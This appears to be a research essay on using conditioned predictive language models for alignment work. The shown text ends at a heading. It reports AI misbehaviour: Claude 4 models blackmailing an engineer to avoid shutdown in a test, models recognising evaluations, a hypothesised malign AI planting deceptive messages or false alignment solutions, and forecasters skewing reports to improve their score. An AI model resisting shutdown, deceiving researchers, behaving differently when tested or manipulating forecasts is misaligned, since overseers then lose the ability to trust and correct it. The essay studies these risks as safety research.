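An early cutoff greatly reduces a model's ability. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion in which guessing scores 25%, TypewriterLM scores 36.1% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scores 65.9%. Part of the gap comes from style, since TypewriterLM rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B dropped to 54.0% when Luo and colleagues rewrote a subset of the questions in older prose. A model with a 1913 cutoff couldn't do alignment research anyway, and a cutoff of 2015 or 2020 would suit that purpose much better. But Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) point out in *Fake Date Tests* that the models built so far with recent cutoffs are several orders of magnitude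 smaller than leading ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling large datasets from existing text now, so that developers can train a strong model on them years later.

Old text can still contain evidence of the present. Luo and colleagues mention a model of London writing from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". They strip out library stamps and web addresses for this reason, but scanning errors are harder to remove. A much more capable predictor could infer from such traces that machines had copied the books long after their publication, and perhaps why people wanted so many of them digitized.

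Asking a fully trained model about an altered past avoids the shortage of data, but the prompt then contradicts the model's training data. Data up to 2022, for example, contains a great deal of evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. Given a prompt that reports one, the model might predict what would have followed the war, as the user wants. It might also predict how the text would continue if the report were part of a novel or a faked record.

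Economists have tested something close to this, because they want to check a model's forecasts on past years. They tell the model to ignore what it knows from after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, which tells the model to answer as though its memory ended on 31 December of a given year. Eliseev and Seleznev devised a test of whether such instructions work. They tell the model to use nothing it knows from after May 2002, give it three economic figures, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. One version of the prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, and the other gives it as 15 February 2030 with the same figures. If the model had set aside everything it knew from after May 2002, its answer should not depend on which date it was given.

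They repeated this for 80 dates, 100 forecasts at a time, with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed. Because a model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, they also moved the cutoff to August 2025, after which the models had little knowledge to ignore, and varied the date up to 2035. Apart from a few cases, the forecasts then changed much less, so hindsight is the most likely explanation. Predicting an altered past requires more than these prompts did, since the model has to ignore what happened and also work out what would have happened instead.

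A fully trained model also has a simple route to its own later existence: somebody built it. Hubinger and colleagues remark in a footnote that a model which takes this into account might bend every altered past towards its own creation. Write M for the fact that people go on to build the model. An ideal predictor that used this fact would weight each possible world w by

P(w) · P(x | w) · P(M | w),

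where x is the prompt, as before. Suppose the prompt describes a war in 2000 that destroyed the computer industry. The worlds in which the industry stays destroyed have a last factor close to zero, and those are the worlds the user was after. The model would predict a quick recovery instead.

### How a condition gets misread

All of these requests depend on the model taking the prompt for what it pretends to be. Suppose a model gives one chance in a million to a newspaper really reporting this week that alignment is solved, and one in a thousand to somebody making up such a report. On reading the report, it should hold the odds at a thousand to one in favour of invention. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

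Fiction is the most obvious kind of invention. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" would suit both a serious book and an April Fools' post. They suggest supplying more observations. The prompt can show the textbook online on several days, none of them 1 April, together with technical reviews, news coverage and signed endorsements from researchers. Each addition multiplies the odds that the textbook is real by how often it accompanies a real textbook divided by how often it accompanies a fake. Ten more news stories therefore add little if whoever invented the first could as easily have invented the rest.

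Recent models have also made the opposite mistake of treating real news as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, describes Google's Gemini 3 Pro editing a newsletter about current events. The model had the correct date but thought it was in the future, and in its reasoning it treated the newsletter as a fictional scenario. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports the same behavior three months later, when the model described real search results in its reasoning as satire, a simulation or a test. These are anecdotes, and the model usually still gave a sensible answer.

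In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced this "date confusion" in a related model, Gemini 3 Flash. They fine-tuned its pretrained version on 10,000 prompts, using answers from another Gemini model in one run and from a different developer's data in another. The confusion appeared only with the Gemini answers. Most of it therefore came from fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about how a purely pretrained predictor would treat a date it had never seen. Removing the examples that mentioned dates barely helped, so the confusion is hard to filter out once a developer's models have it.

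A model may also treat the text as a prompt. The internet now contains many prompts, and when a text is sufficiently unlikely, the best explanation is often that somebody wrote it to get a prediction out of a model. Even a model that predicts the internet perfectly could treat the text as an entry in a collection of prompts. The most probable continuation may then be more prompt, in which case a user who describes a breakthrough and waits for the paper would get further description of the breakthrough.

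The model's own earlier output causes a different problem. A language model generates a long text one token at a time, adding each token to the prompt for the next. If it identifies the text as its own, it is predicting what it would itself write next. Any answer is then correct, so facts about researchers or the world no longer constrain the prediction.

A model may also explain inconsistencies in the evidence wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a video with small violations of the laws of physics, which a model might take for an animated film. They suggest having a second AI produce the material, or giving the model only that AI's output, such as a classifier's report that a picture contains a dog, so that the model has no faulty picture to examine. They also worry that a predicted person may notice something is wrong. If someone runs a company by having a model continue an interview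 with Bill Gates, the questions may become so odd that the predicted Gates concludes he is in a simulation, and it is hard to say what he would do then.

### Why a perfect disguise is unlikely

One response to these problems is to make the condition indistinguishable from a real observation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes is vastly harder than confirming them, which takes a single multiplication. A newspaper from a future in which somebody has factored the number could print the primes, and a reader could check them at once, but a forger who can't find the primes couldn't fake that newspaper. The same argument applies to any problem that is much harder to solve than to check.

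The user can leave such details out and let the model fill in whatever is likely. But it is hard to be sure none remain, and a document that lacks exactly the details nobody can fake may look suspicious. The signed endorsements in the textbook example pose the same problem. Digital signatures are easy to verify and hard to forge, so the user would have to persuade real researchers to sign praise for a book that doesn't exist.

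Nobody seems to have tested directly how often models recognize that an invented world is invented. The nearest evidence comes from safety testing, where developers also build an artificial situation and hope that the model treats it as real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same developer's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction in the internal activity of all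 six models it examined, so models represent the difference even when nobody asks about it.

Many of these tests are exam questions, which are easier to spot than a carefully forged news archive. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they act on that knowledge. Still, the trend is unfavorable for disguise, because a forgery has to fool the most capable models, which are the ones worth asking for predictions.

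Li and colleagues found another obstacle to having a second AI write the condition. Text carries the style of the model that wrote it, and other models detect that style. Conversations from Claude models looked more like real use to every judge than conversations from GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even when the judging model rewrote the last nine messages.

### Answering a prompt as if it were real

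The alternative is to let the model recognise that it is being prompted, but still have it predict what the training data would contain if the world described in the prompt were real. Hubinger and colleagues find this generalisation plausible but uncertain, since ordinary pretraining doesn't specifically favour it. They expect developers to work on it even without safety reasons, because a model that merely extends prompts isn't useful.

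*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence from a related technique, in which developers train a model on invented documents that all assume some false fact. The Llama model in that work rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still shifted its beliefs. But this technique puts the condition into the training data, so every imagined world requires a new training run.

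Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, moved the condition into the prompt. They generated roughly ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each, written as though the fact were true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document with its fact stated in a tag at the top. To test the model, they put facts it had never seen into the tag and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on ten thousand raised it to 86%. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model's internal activity when it read such facts, but mostly stopped appearing after training.

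The tag is undisguised, so this is the closest thing yet to a model that recognizes a condition and answers within it. But the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and when users pushed back, the model backed down more often than one trained on a single fact. It did worst on facts dated after its training data, which are the ones a user would need in order to ask about the future. It tended to attribute those facts to the prompt. One false fact is also far simpler than an altered history, in which the model has to work out thousands of consequences that aren't in any tag.

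Armstrong's erasure event sometimes really happens, so the oracle can have full information about what the erasure device is for and still be right to treat its signal as true. By contrast, a language model that misreads an invented article from 2050 never gets a score that would correct the mistake.

Date tags could recover part of this advantage. If developers condition the model on a tag for next month and keep training in order of date, they can later score its prediction against what people wrote that month, provided that nobody acted on the prediction in the meantime. They can't score predictions about an altered present or past this way, because those conditions never come true.

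## Keeping other AI systems out of the predicted world

A model may interpret a prompt exactly as its user intended and still produce a dangerous text, because an AI system in the predicted world may have written that text. A reader of Armstrong's contest had already raised this worry about the predicted forum posts.

### Messages planted by a future AI

One entry in *Contest* had people promise that, whenever the oracle's answer stayed hidden, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The commenter who proposed this also warned that if people keep consulting oracles whose forecasts overlap in time, each message can pass on the contents of a later one, so information can travel back from decades ahead. If a malign AI takes over at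 any point, it can write the messages from then on, and they will reach people who still have time to stop it. The commenter concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers.

The oracle does nothing wrong in this story. It correctly predicts what somebody would write, and the manipulation comes from the predicted author.

Wei Dai pointed out that planting a message in a counterfactual oracle's forecast takes an unusual kind of AI. The oracle predicts the world in which an erasure hides its answer, so the AI that plants the message lives in a world where nobody reads the forecast. It spends effort and risks discovery there to bring about a benefit in a course of events that didn't happen, in which there was no erasure and people read the message.

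Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging. In the standard example, someone tosses a coin, shows you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, they would have given you $10,000, but only if they had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, yet people disposed to pay do better on average.

The erasure rate determines how good the bargain is for the AI. Let ε be the probability of an erasure, c the cost of planting a message in the erased world, and G the gain in the other one. Before the random draw, a policy of planting messages is worth

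(1 − ε) · G − ε · c.

With one erasure per thousand questions, the gain counts 999 times as heavily as the cost. An AI that chooses the best policy in advance would therefore plant the message even for a small gain, while an AI that cares only about the world it finds itself in would not. Rarer erasures make an oracle more useful, but they also give the first kind of AI more reason to plant the message.

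Armstrong analysed the problem in 2019 and found several ways to weaken the chain. It breaks at any date that no oracle's forecast covers. Operators could also define an erasure to hide the answers of every oracle consulted during the forecast period, which keeps other oracles' messages out of the predicted world. A commenter in the contest thread suggested that if an oracle forecasts N days ahead, people should stop using oracles for N days after its erasure and compensate customers from "erasure insurance". Armstrong at first thought the chain could only hasten a malign AI that was coming anyway, but later realised that two oracles might cooperate to bring one about.

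He also worried that an AI that had taken over the erased world could bribe an oracle, rewarding it for a helpful message by making its forecast come true. A language model that only predicts has no use for such a reward. But it could still reproduce deceptive text written by an AI in the predicted world, even if that AI didn't care about other worlds. For example, an AI that wanted to fool the researchers around it might publish a false solution to alignment, and a model that predicted that publication would show us the same false solution.

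### The better the text, the likelier an AI wrote it

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect this problem to grow. First, as AI systems write more of the internet, any given article is more likely to come from one. Second, as the systems improve, high quality becomes evidence that an AI wrote the text. In their chess example, an exceptionally strong game from 1990 almost certainly came from great human players, while one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer.

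Mathematics reached the same point in 2026, when AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If a prompt shows a proof of a famous conjecture, the likely author is a brilliant person if the proof is dated 2016, but an AI if it is dated late 2026. Those systems, however, wrote their proofs because people had asked for them, and the proofs were correct. An argument that the author is malign must therefore show both that the text points to an AI and that this AI would use the text against its readers.

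The second step doesn't require any malign AI in the training data. A good predictor gives some probability to the existence of such systems, and raises that probability when it is given evidence that people alone would rarely produce. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superhuman AI before anyone builds it.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" concludes that if malign AI is unlikely to arise, predicting the future is safe, but the research is also less needed. If malign AI is likely to arise, the predictions will include what that AI produces. Conditioning would therefore succeed only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway, unless the user can find a condition that makes the predicted world safer than the real one.

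### How improbable a prompt can be

Suppose the model gives probability m to the hypothesis that a malign superhuman AI already exists. Let s be the chance that such an AI would make the world match the prompt, and h the chance that people would produce the requested text without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a malign author given the prompt is

m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·h).

Here m is 1 in 10,000. The middle column of the table assumes that a malign AI would certainly match the prompt, and the last column assumes that it would match one time in a hundred.

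| Chance that people produce the text | Malign author, matching certain | Malign author, matching 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 9% |

If a malign AI would certainly produce text matching the prompt, the chance that one wrote the text reaches 50% when people are as unlikely to have written it as a malign AI is to exist. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a lower limit on the probability of any condition that is safe to use. Adding detail to the prompt doesn't help if the same author could have faked the detail too, as in an ordinary hoax.

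The probabilities in the formula are the model's, which may differ from the user's. A user may think a nuclear war fairly likely while the model, with a better understanding of international politics, assigns it almost no probability. A prompt about the war would then fall below the floor without the user noticing. For future events, the user can ask the model for its probabilities first, but this is harder when the prompt describes an altered present.

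The argument depends heavily on s. Hubinger and colleagues put it close to one because an AI that knew what people would ask could arrange for the world to fit, and they acknowledge that the lower bound falls if the AI couldn't do this. There is good reason to think it does fall, because prompts that contradict one another can't all match the same world, so the chances of matching them add up to at most one. If a user is equally likely to describe a world after a nuclear war, after a solar flare or with a collapse in AI funding, and these descriptions are mutually exclusive, s averages no more than a third. This limit is weaker for a one-document prompt, since an AI could publish thousands of documents and needs only one to match. A standard prompt that everybody uses would be the easiest to match.

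The floor should apply to the improbability of the achievement a prompt describes. Applied literally, it would also rule out ordinary prompts, because the chance that somebody writes one particular article of five hundred words is far below 1 in 10,000. But a malign AI would be just as unlikely to choose those words, so the improbability of the wording cancels out of the formula. A long prompt about a modest result can therefore be much safer than a short prompt about an extraordinary one.

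Taking many samples increases the risk. If each sample independently has probability p of coming from a malign author, the chance that at least one of n samples does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 9%, as in the first row of the table, ten samples give a 61% chance. On average, a user will draw about 1/p samples to get one from a malign author.

Taking more samples adds the most risk when whether one sample is malign is independent of the others. But the model may put nearly all its probability on malign AI existing in the predicted world, or on it not existing, even though the user is unsure which is true. Then either every sample is safe or none is, and taking more doesn't add to the user's risk. If the model splits its probability between the two, Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing several answers and taking the majority. This works only if a malign answer does no harm before the comparison,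 and they worry that the predicted AI might try to attack the computers that run the model.

### Whether a weak model can imitate a strong one

An obvious objection is that a model can't write text that requires more ability than it has. A weak chess player who tries to predict a grandmaster's next move will still pick weak moves. By the same reasoning, a model that can't manipulate people better than a person could shouldn't be able to do so by imitating a superhuman manipulator.

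Hubinger and colleagues reply that the model only needs to understand that such an AI could exist and what it might want. They compare the model to a human alignment researcher who does their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. The researcher is only human, but nobody should trust their advice, and hundreds of such people working together could be a serious threat.

The reply shows that the text would be untrustworthy, but it doesn't support the much stronger assumption that reading such a text is always fatal, which Hubinger and colleagues make when they compare remedies. Reviewers have some chance of catching a flaw that a human-level saboteur has hidden in a proposal. The stronger assumption becomes reasonable only as the model's abilities pass those of its readers.

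### Whether models notice AI authors

In early tests, Hubinger and colleagues found a sign that models already attribute text to AI. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" after the essay, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words before the essay, it continued with the name Sophia. They take the difference as a hint that the model had recognised the style of its own text.

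This evidence is weak. The model had been fine-tuned, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The first answer is also less of a contrast than it seems, because Sophia is the name of a well-known humanoid robot. The team got the same result when they repeated the test that day but not when they tried again later, although the settings should have produced the same output each time.

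Later work asked models directly whether they had written a text, with mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one that found models had some ability to tell their own writing from other text, which fine-tuning could greatly improve. Another found that models picked the answer they thought best, regardless of who had written it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below the 90% baseline when asked whether a text was theirs, partly because they rarely said yes, and they did worse on longer texts.

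However, a model's predictions can depend on a text's origin even when the model can't report that origin. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Fine-tuned models had lower entropy after text they had written than after text from other models, even when the researchers told every model to write as a pirate or a scientist.

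The entropy result is closer to the original claim than the question-and-answer tests, because it concerns what the model predicts next. It shows that who wrote a text can change the model's prediction even when the prompt never mentions the author. But recognising its own style is different from inferring that some unknown AI wrote an unusually good paper, and none of these tests involved an author with harmful aims.

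### Worlds where AI progress stops

The most direct remedy is a prompt that describes a world where nobody could have built a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster at the chip factories, a breakdown of international supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a catastrophic solar flare. In their most extreme example, a nuclear war sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for decades with no risk of anyone building an AI in the meantime. The event has to be reasonably likely by the model's estimate, but it doesn't have to be desirable, since it only happens in the prediction.

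Each such event brings the condition's probability closer to the floor. Suppose the model gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 100 and the researchers a 1 in 10 chance of success after it. The combined probability is 1 in 1,000, the first row of the table. If success has only a 1 in 100 chance, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000. The risk is then already 50%, assuming matching is certain. But the condition also rules out any AI that somebody might have built during those decades, which may be by far the larger danger for a distant date.

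Setting the predicted date only a year or two ahead also leaves less time for anyone to build a malign AI. But people are much less likely to solve alignment completely within one year than within thirty, so asking for a complete solution over the shorter period can make the model more likely to predict one written by an AI. Training only on old text, from a time when a superhuman AI was less plausible, lowers the baseline probability the model gives to such an AI existing.

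*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* also warns that a predicted character may care about the world outside the prediction. Such a character could behave well and deceive readers only when asked for something that matters in reality, such as the design of an AI, so ordinary tests might never reveal it. Jose suggests describing the researchers as highly sceptical that they live in a simulation, or describing a world with tools that detect such characters. Each addition makes the condition less likely, so the user has to ask for less in the rest of it.

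### Worlds with better AI

Another remedy is to leave AI in the predicted world but make it likely to be well-meaning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt describing a world in which all the major laboratories have adopted a particular safe method, such as whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software. Any AI that wrote the predicted text would then probably be trustworthy.

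The drawback is that the user must know which method is safe, and anyone who knew that could build the safe AI directly. The predicted world might still have advantages that are hard to arrange in reality, such as laboratories that cooperate and test one another's systems thoroughly. The user could also describe announcements that a technique works, without giving the technique's details. If the model assigns the technique a moderate probability of working, the announcements raise that probability. If it assigns almost none, the announcements are more likely to mean that the people making them were mistaken or deceived.

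Hubinger and colleagues conclude that nobody understands alignment well enough to rely on this approach. They recommend it mainly as a backup to a condition meant to exclude AI altogether. They also consider asking the model which condition to use. People are more likely to make progress on that narrow question than to solve alignment, so an answer is less suspicious. The user would still need a reason to trust the author of that answer.

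### Training data without AI text

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data. The model would still learn about AI from what people write about it, but it would never have to predict an AI's words. With luck, it would treat its "camera" as recording only human writing, and would keep predicting human authors even in a world full of AI.

Keeping other AI systems out of the predicted world has become much harder since 2023. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. After correcting for their detectors' known errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024,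 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The share varied by source. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, and it was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. But selecting useful pages doesn't necessarily favour human-written ones. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 how-to articles and classed about 10% of the sites it found as mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3% of random sites from Common Crawl.

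Researchers also use LLMs to help write papers, the texts a user asking for alignment work would most want to keep. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) collects earlier estimates of LLM use, including 7–15% of peer reviews at computer science conferences in 2023–24 and over 15% of journal articles from some regional groups by mid-2024.

A filter can fail even if it misses only a little AI text. If 24% of pages contain AI text and a filter catches nine in ten of them without discarding any human pages, about 3% of the remaining pages still contain AI text. Those pages contradict the rule the model is supposed to learn, because a model that never predicted AI text would do badly on them. Real detectors can miss far more. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English.

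These figures are strong evidence that a text's author is increasingly likely to be an AI, but they provide little evidence about whether that author is malign. They also include pages that people wrote and then had a model revise, so a strict filter would remove much recent human thought.

A malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants, which Hubinger and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious problem. Because people would write the text, it would pass even a perfect filter, and a model that had learned to predict only human writing could still predict it.

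### How the training data portrays AI

If AI authors can't be kept out, it matters what kind of authors the model expects them to be. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner argued in 2025 that text predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals might teach models to behave that way. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that one more story adds very little to everything people have written, and that developers could filter such stories out if they mattered.

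*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first version used ordinary data. The second used the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two used ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

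| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI improved the model's choices even in scenarios they didn't cover, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. The documents about bad AI had no effect outside their own scenarios. After further training to be helpful and safe, and when prompted to behave well, the model trained on the documents about good AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

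The filter in this experiment removed text about AI, regardless of who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a different remedy, which is to remove all text written by AI. The two approaches can conflict, because language models wrote the invented documents that worked so well, and a developer who removed all AI-written text would have to remove those documents too.

The experiment measured a model's predictions about a character identified as an AI. It therefore bears on the second step of the malign-author argument, whether an AI author would be malign, but not on the first. The approach resembles the remedy of describing a world with better AI, except that developers change the model's predictions in training instead of in each prompt. Choosing the better of two actions is also very different from writing an honest research paper.

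The most direct support comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Hubinger, 2026), which investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer when they faced shutdown in a fictional test. The paper concluded that the models had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's intended principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

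This is close to what we would expect from the theory of conditioned predictors. The prompt suggests a type of story and the story suggests a type of AI, so changing the stories changes the AI. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

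Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to reproduce the effect of the good and bad stories on a model the size of o4-mini, which was then given the kind of reasoning training that current models receive. On multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the stories changed the answers in the expected direction, though by less. In conversation tests, models trained on the good stories did about as well as models trained on the bad ones. In tests where the models acted on their own, the average results didn't differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither.

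Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little contrary training can undo the effect. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who put a charter of fair rules ahead of profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter as before.

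Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report a similar split between what a model says and how it develops. They trained models on documents that presented cheating on training tasks as acceptable, then rewarded the models for cheating. The documents were supposed to prevent the cheating from making the models misbehave more broadly. The models spoke favourably of cheating, as intended, but the cheating still had that effect.

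These failures matter a great deal for the models people use, nearly all of which have been fine-tuned, and less for a purely pretrained predictor, which gets no later training that could undo the effect. They also show that a user can't learn what kind of AI a model would predict just by asking it what AI systems are like.

### Smaller tasks and checkable answers

The remaining remedies are meant to limit what an AI can do if it is the author. One is to split a large problem into parts and run a separate prediction for each. Each part covers a short period and needs only a modest result, so it stays well above the floor. However, this requires many samples, which adds the risk described earlier.

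The parts also have to run in parallel. If the user puts one prediction's results into the prompt for the next, the second prediction starts from a world where a year's research has appeared overnight. That is much less likely than a year's research appearing in a year, and it becomes less likely with each round. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model would eventually predict the correct explanation, that a predictor like itself had produced the research. But it might not predict that this predictor is safe. The restriction rules out most schemes in which later work builds on earlier answers, and alignment research seems hard to do without them.

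The other approach is to accept only answers that a machine can check, such as formal proofs. Hubinger and colleagues were pessimistic about it in 2023, because people don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI. They also thought a checker might have flaws, especially if people then read the text it had approved. The first objection is now much weaker for mathematics, where proof checkers confirm long AI-written proofs of major results. It still holds for alignment, where the hard part is often saying precisely what a proof should establish.

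The danger from reading the text is easier to avoid. A theorem has many valid proofs, and a malign author could choose one that carries a message. But someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can have the machine check the proof, report the verdict and delete the rest. The model then works much like the low-bandwidth oracle in *Contest*, which has to pick its answer from a short list. The reader receives a single bit, so the author could only influence the reader by attacking the checker. The drawback is that the reader doesn't learn why the theorem is true.

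## Working out what a predictor reports when its report changes the outcome

Even if no AI system has planted anything in the predicted world, people may read a prediction and act on it. The right answer depends on whether the predictor takes its own effect into account. Pretraining neither rewards nor punishes a model for doing this, but the model may have learned how. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training text probably includes people reasoning about the future while accounting for their own and other people's predictions. A model that can continue such reasoning might apply it to its own forecasts.

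### One event, three forecasts

Suppose a town's petrol stations may run dry this week. If nobody reads a forecast, the probability is 0.3. If the local paper prints a forecast p, the probability becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,

because a low forecast reassures drivers and a high one sends them out to fill their tanks.

Suppose a counterfactual oracle reports a probability of 0.3 for an event, which is correct as long as nobody reads the report. Publishing a forecast p changes the event's probability to 0.2 + 0.5p, so publishing 0.3 raises it to 0.35. A forecast that is still correct after publication must satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the only solution is 0.4.

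Now take a forecaster that minimises its expected squared error and knows how drivers will react. Its error is (1 − p)² if the stations run dry and p² if they don't, so on average it is

f(p)·(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))·p² = f(p)·(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, which is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster therefore announces that a shortage is impossible, although the stations will then run dry one time in five.

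The expected error is still the variance of the outcome, here f(1 − f), plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, but now the forecast affects both terms.

| Forecast | Probability once printed | Variance | Squared gap | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (counterfactual) | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 (self-consistent) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (error-minimising) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

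The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected error of the three, even though it has no gap. Forecasting 0 creates a gap of 0.04 but makes the week easier to predict.

The 0.3 gives an official a baseline for deciding whether to order extra deliveries. The 0.4 is useful to a driver who reads the paper and wants to know the chance of finding petrol. The 0 isn't useful to anyone as a probability, though this town happens to benefit from hearing it.

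That benefit is accidental. In a slightly more nervous town, where a forecast of p makes the probability of a shortage 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p. The error is lowest when p = 1, so the best forecast is that a shortage is certain, and announcing it makes a shortage 80% likely.

Language models train on the logarithmic score instead of squared error, but a forecaster that maximises its expected log score still understates the risk in the first town. It reports about 0.18, and the true probability is then about 0.29. It never reports 0, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

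### Choosing between forecasts that come true

The first town has only one self-consistent forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle with two. If it reports an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, those become the true probabilities, and the same happens if it reports 30% and 70%. Both reports are accurate. But an accurate report of probability q has an expected log score of

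q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is about −0.50 for 80/20 and −0.61 for 30/70. Of these two, an oracle that maximises its expected score picks 80/20. An oracle that simply reports the probabilities it believes has no preference, so something else has to settle the matter, such as which consistent forecast it happens to find first.

The maximiser doesn't need to care about A. It prefers 80/20 because those odds are closer to certainty.

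Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with higher stakes. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so rewarding accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely. If the AI may report any number, it gets the lowest expected error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely.

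The worry is that a predictor with enough influence, choosing its reports for their expected score, would favour stable and simple futures because they are easier to predict, whether or not anybody wanted them. For example, Hubinger and colleagues remark that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

People's reactions limit this to some extent, since they usually won't carry out a plan that is forecast to end in disaster. But a forecast only has to look good to its readers, who may misjudge the distant future. Some bad forecasts also come true because each person gains by acting on them. Anyone who hears that share prices will fall is better off selling, even though everybody would prefer that prices rose. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* presents attractive forecasts as somewhat less of a concern, because a forecast only needs to look good enough for people to go along with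 it, and the predictor gains nothing by making it look better.

The same post also gives a reason to doubt that training would produce a maximiser. Both kinds of oracle estimate the probabilities, but the honest one simply reports them, while the maximiser also has to calculate which report would score best. On past data, where the outcome is fixed, the two always give the same report. The extra calculation therefore doesn't improve the score in training, and a training process that favours simple solutions should leave it out.

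This is a good argument, but it covers only pretraining. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a maximiser could still arise. A model might run its own search and rank candidate predictions by expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best record in live use, which would favour models that influenced outcomes in ways that improved their record. A model trained only on history might also generalise to maximising its expected score once it had information that people would act on its answers. Even an honest model would need some other basis for choosing between two forecasts that would each come true if reported.

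### Where repeated training settles

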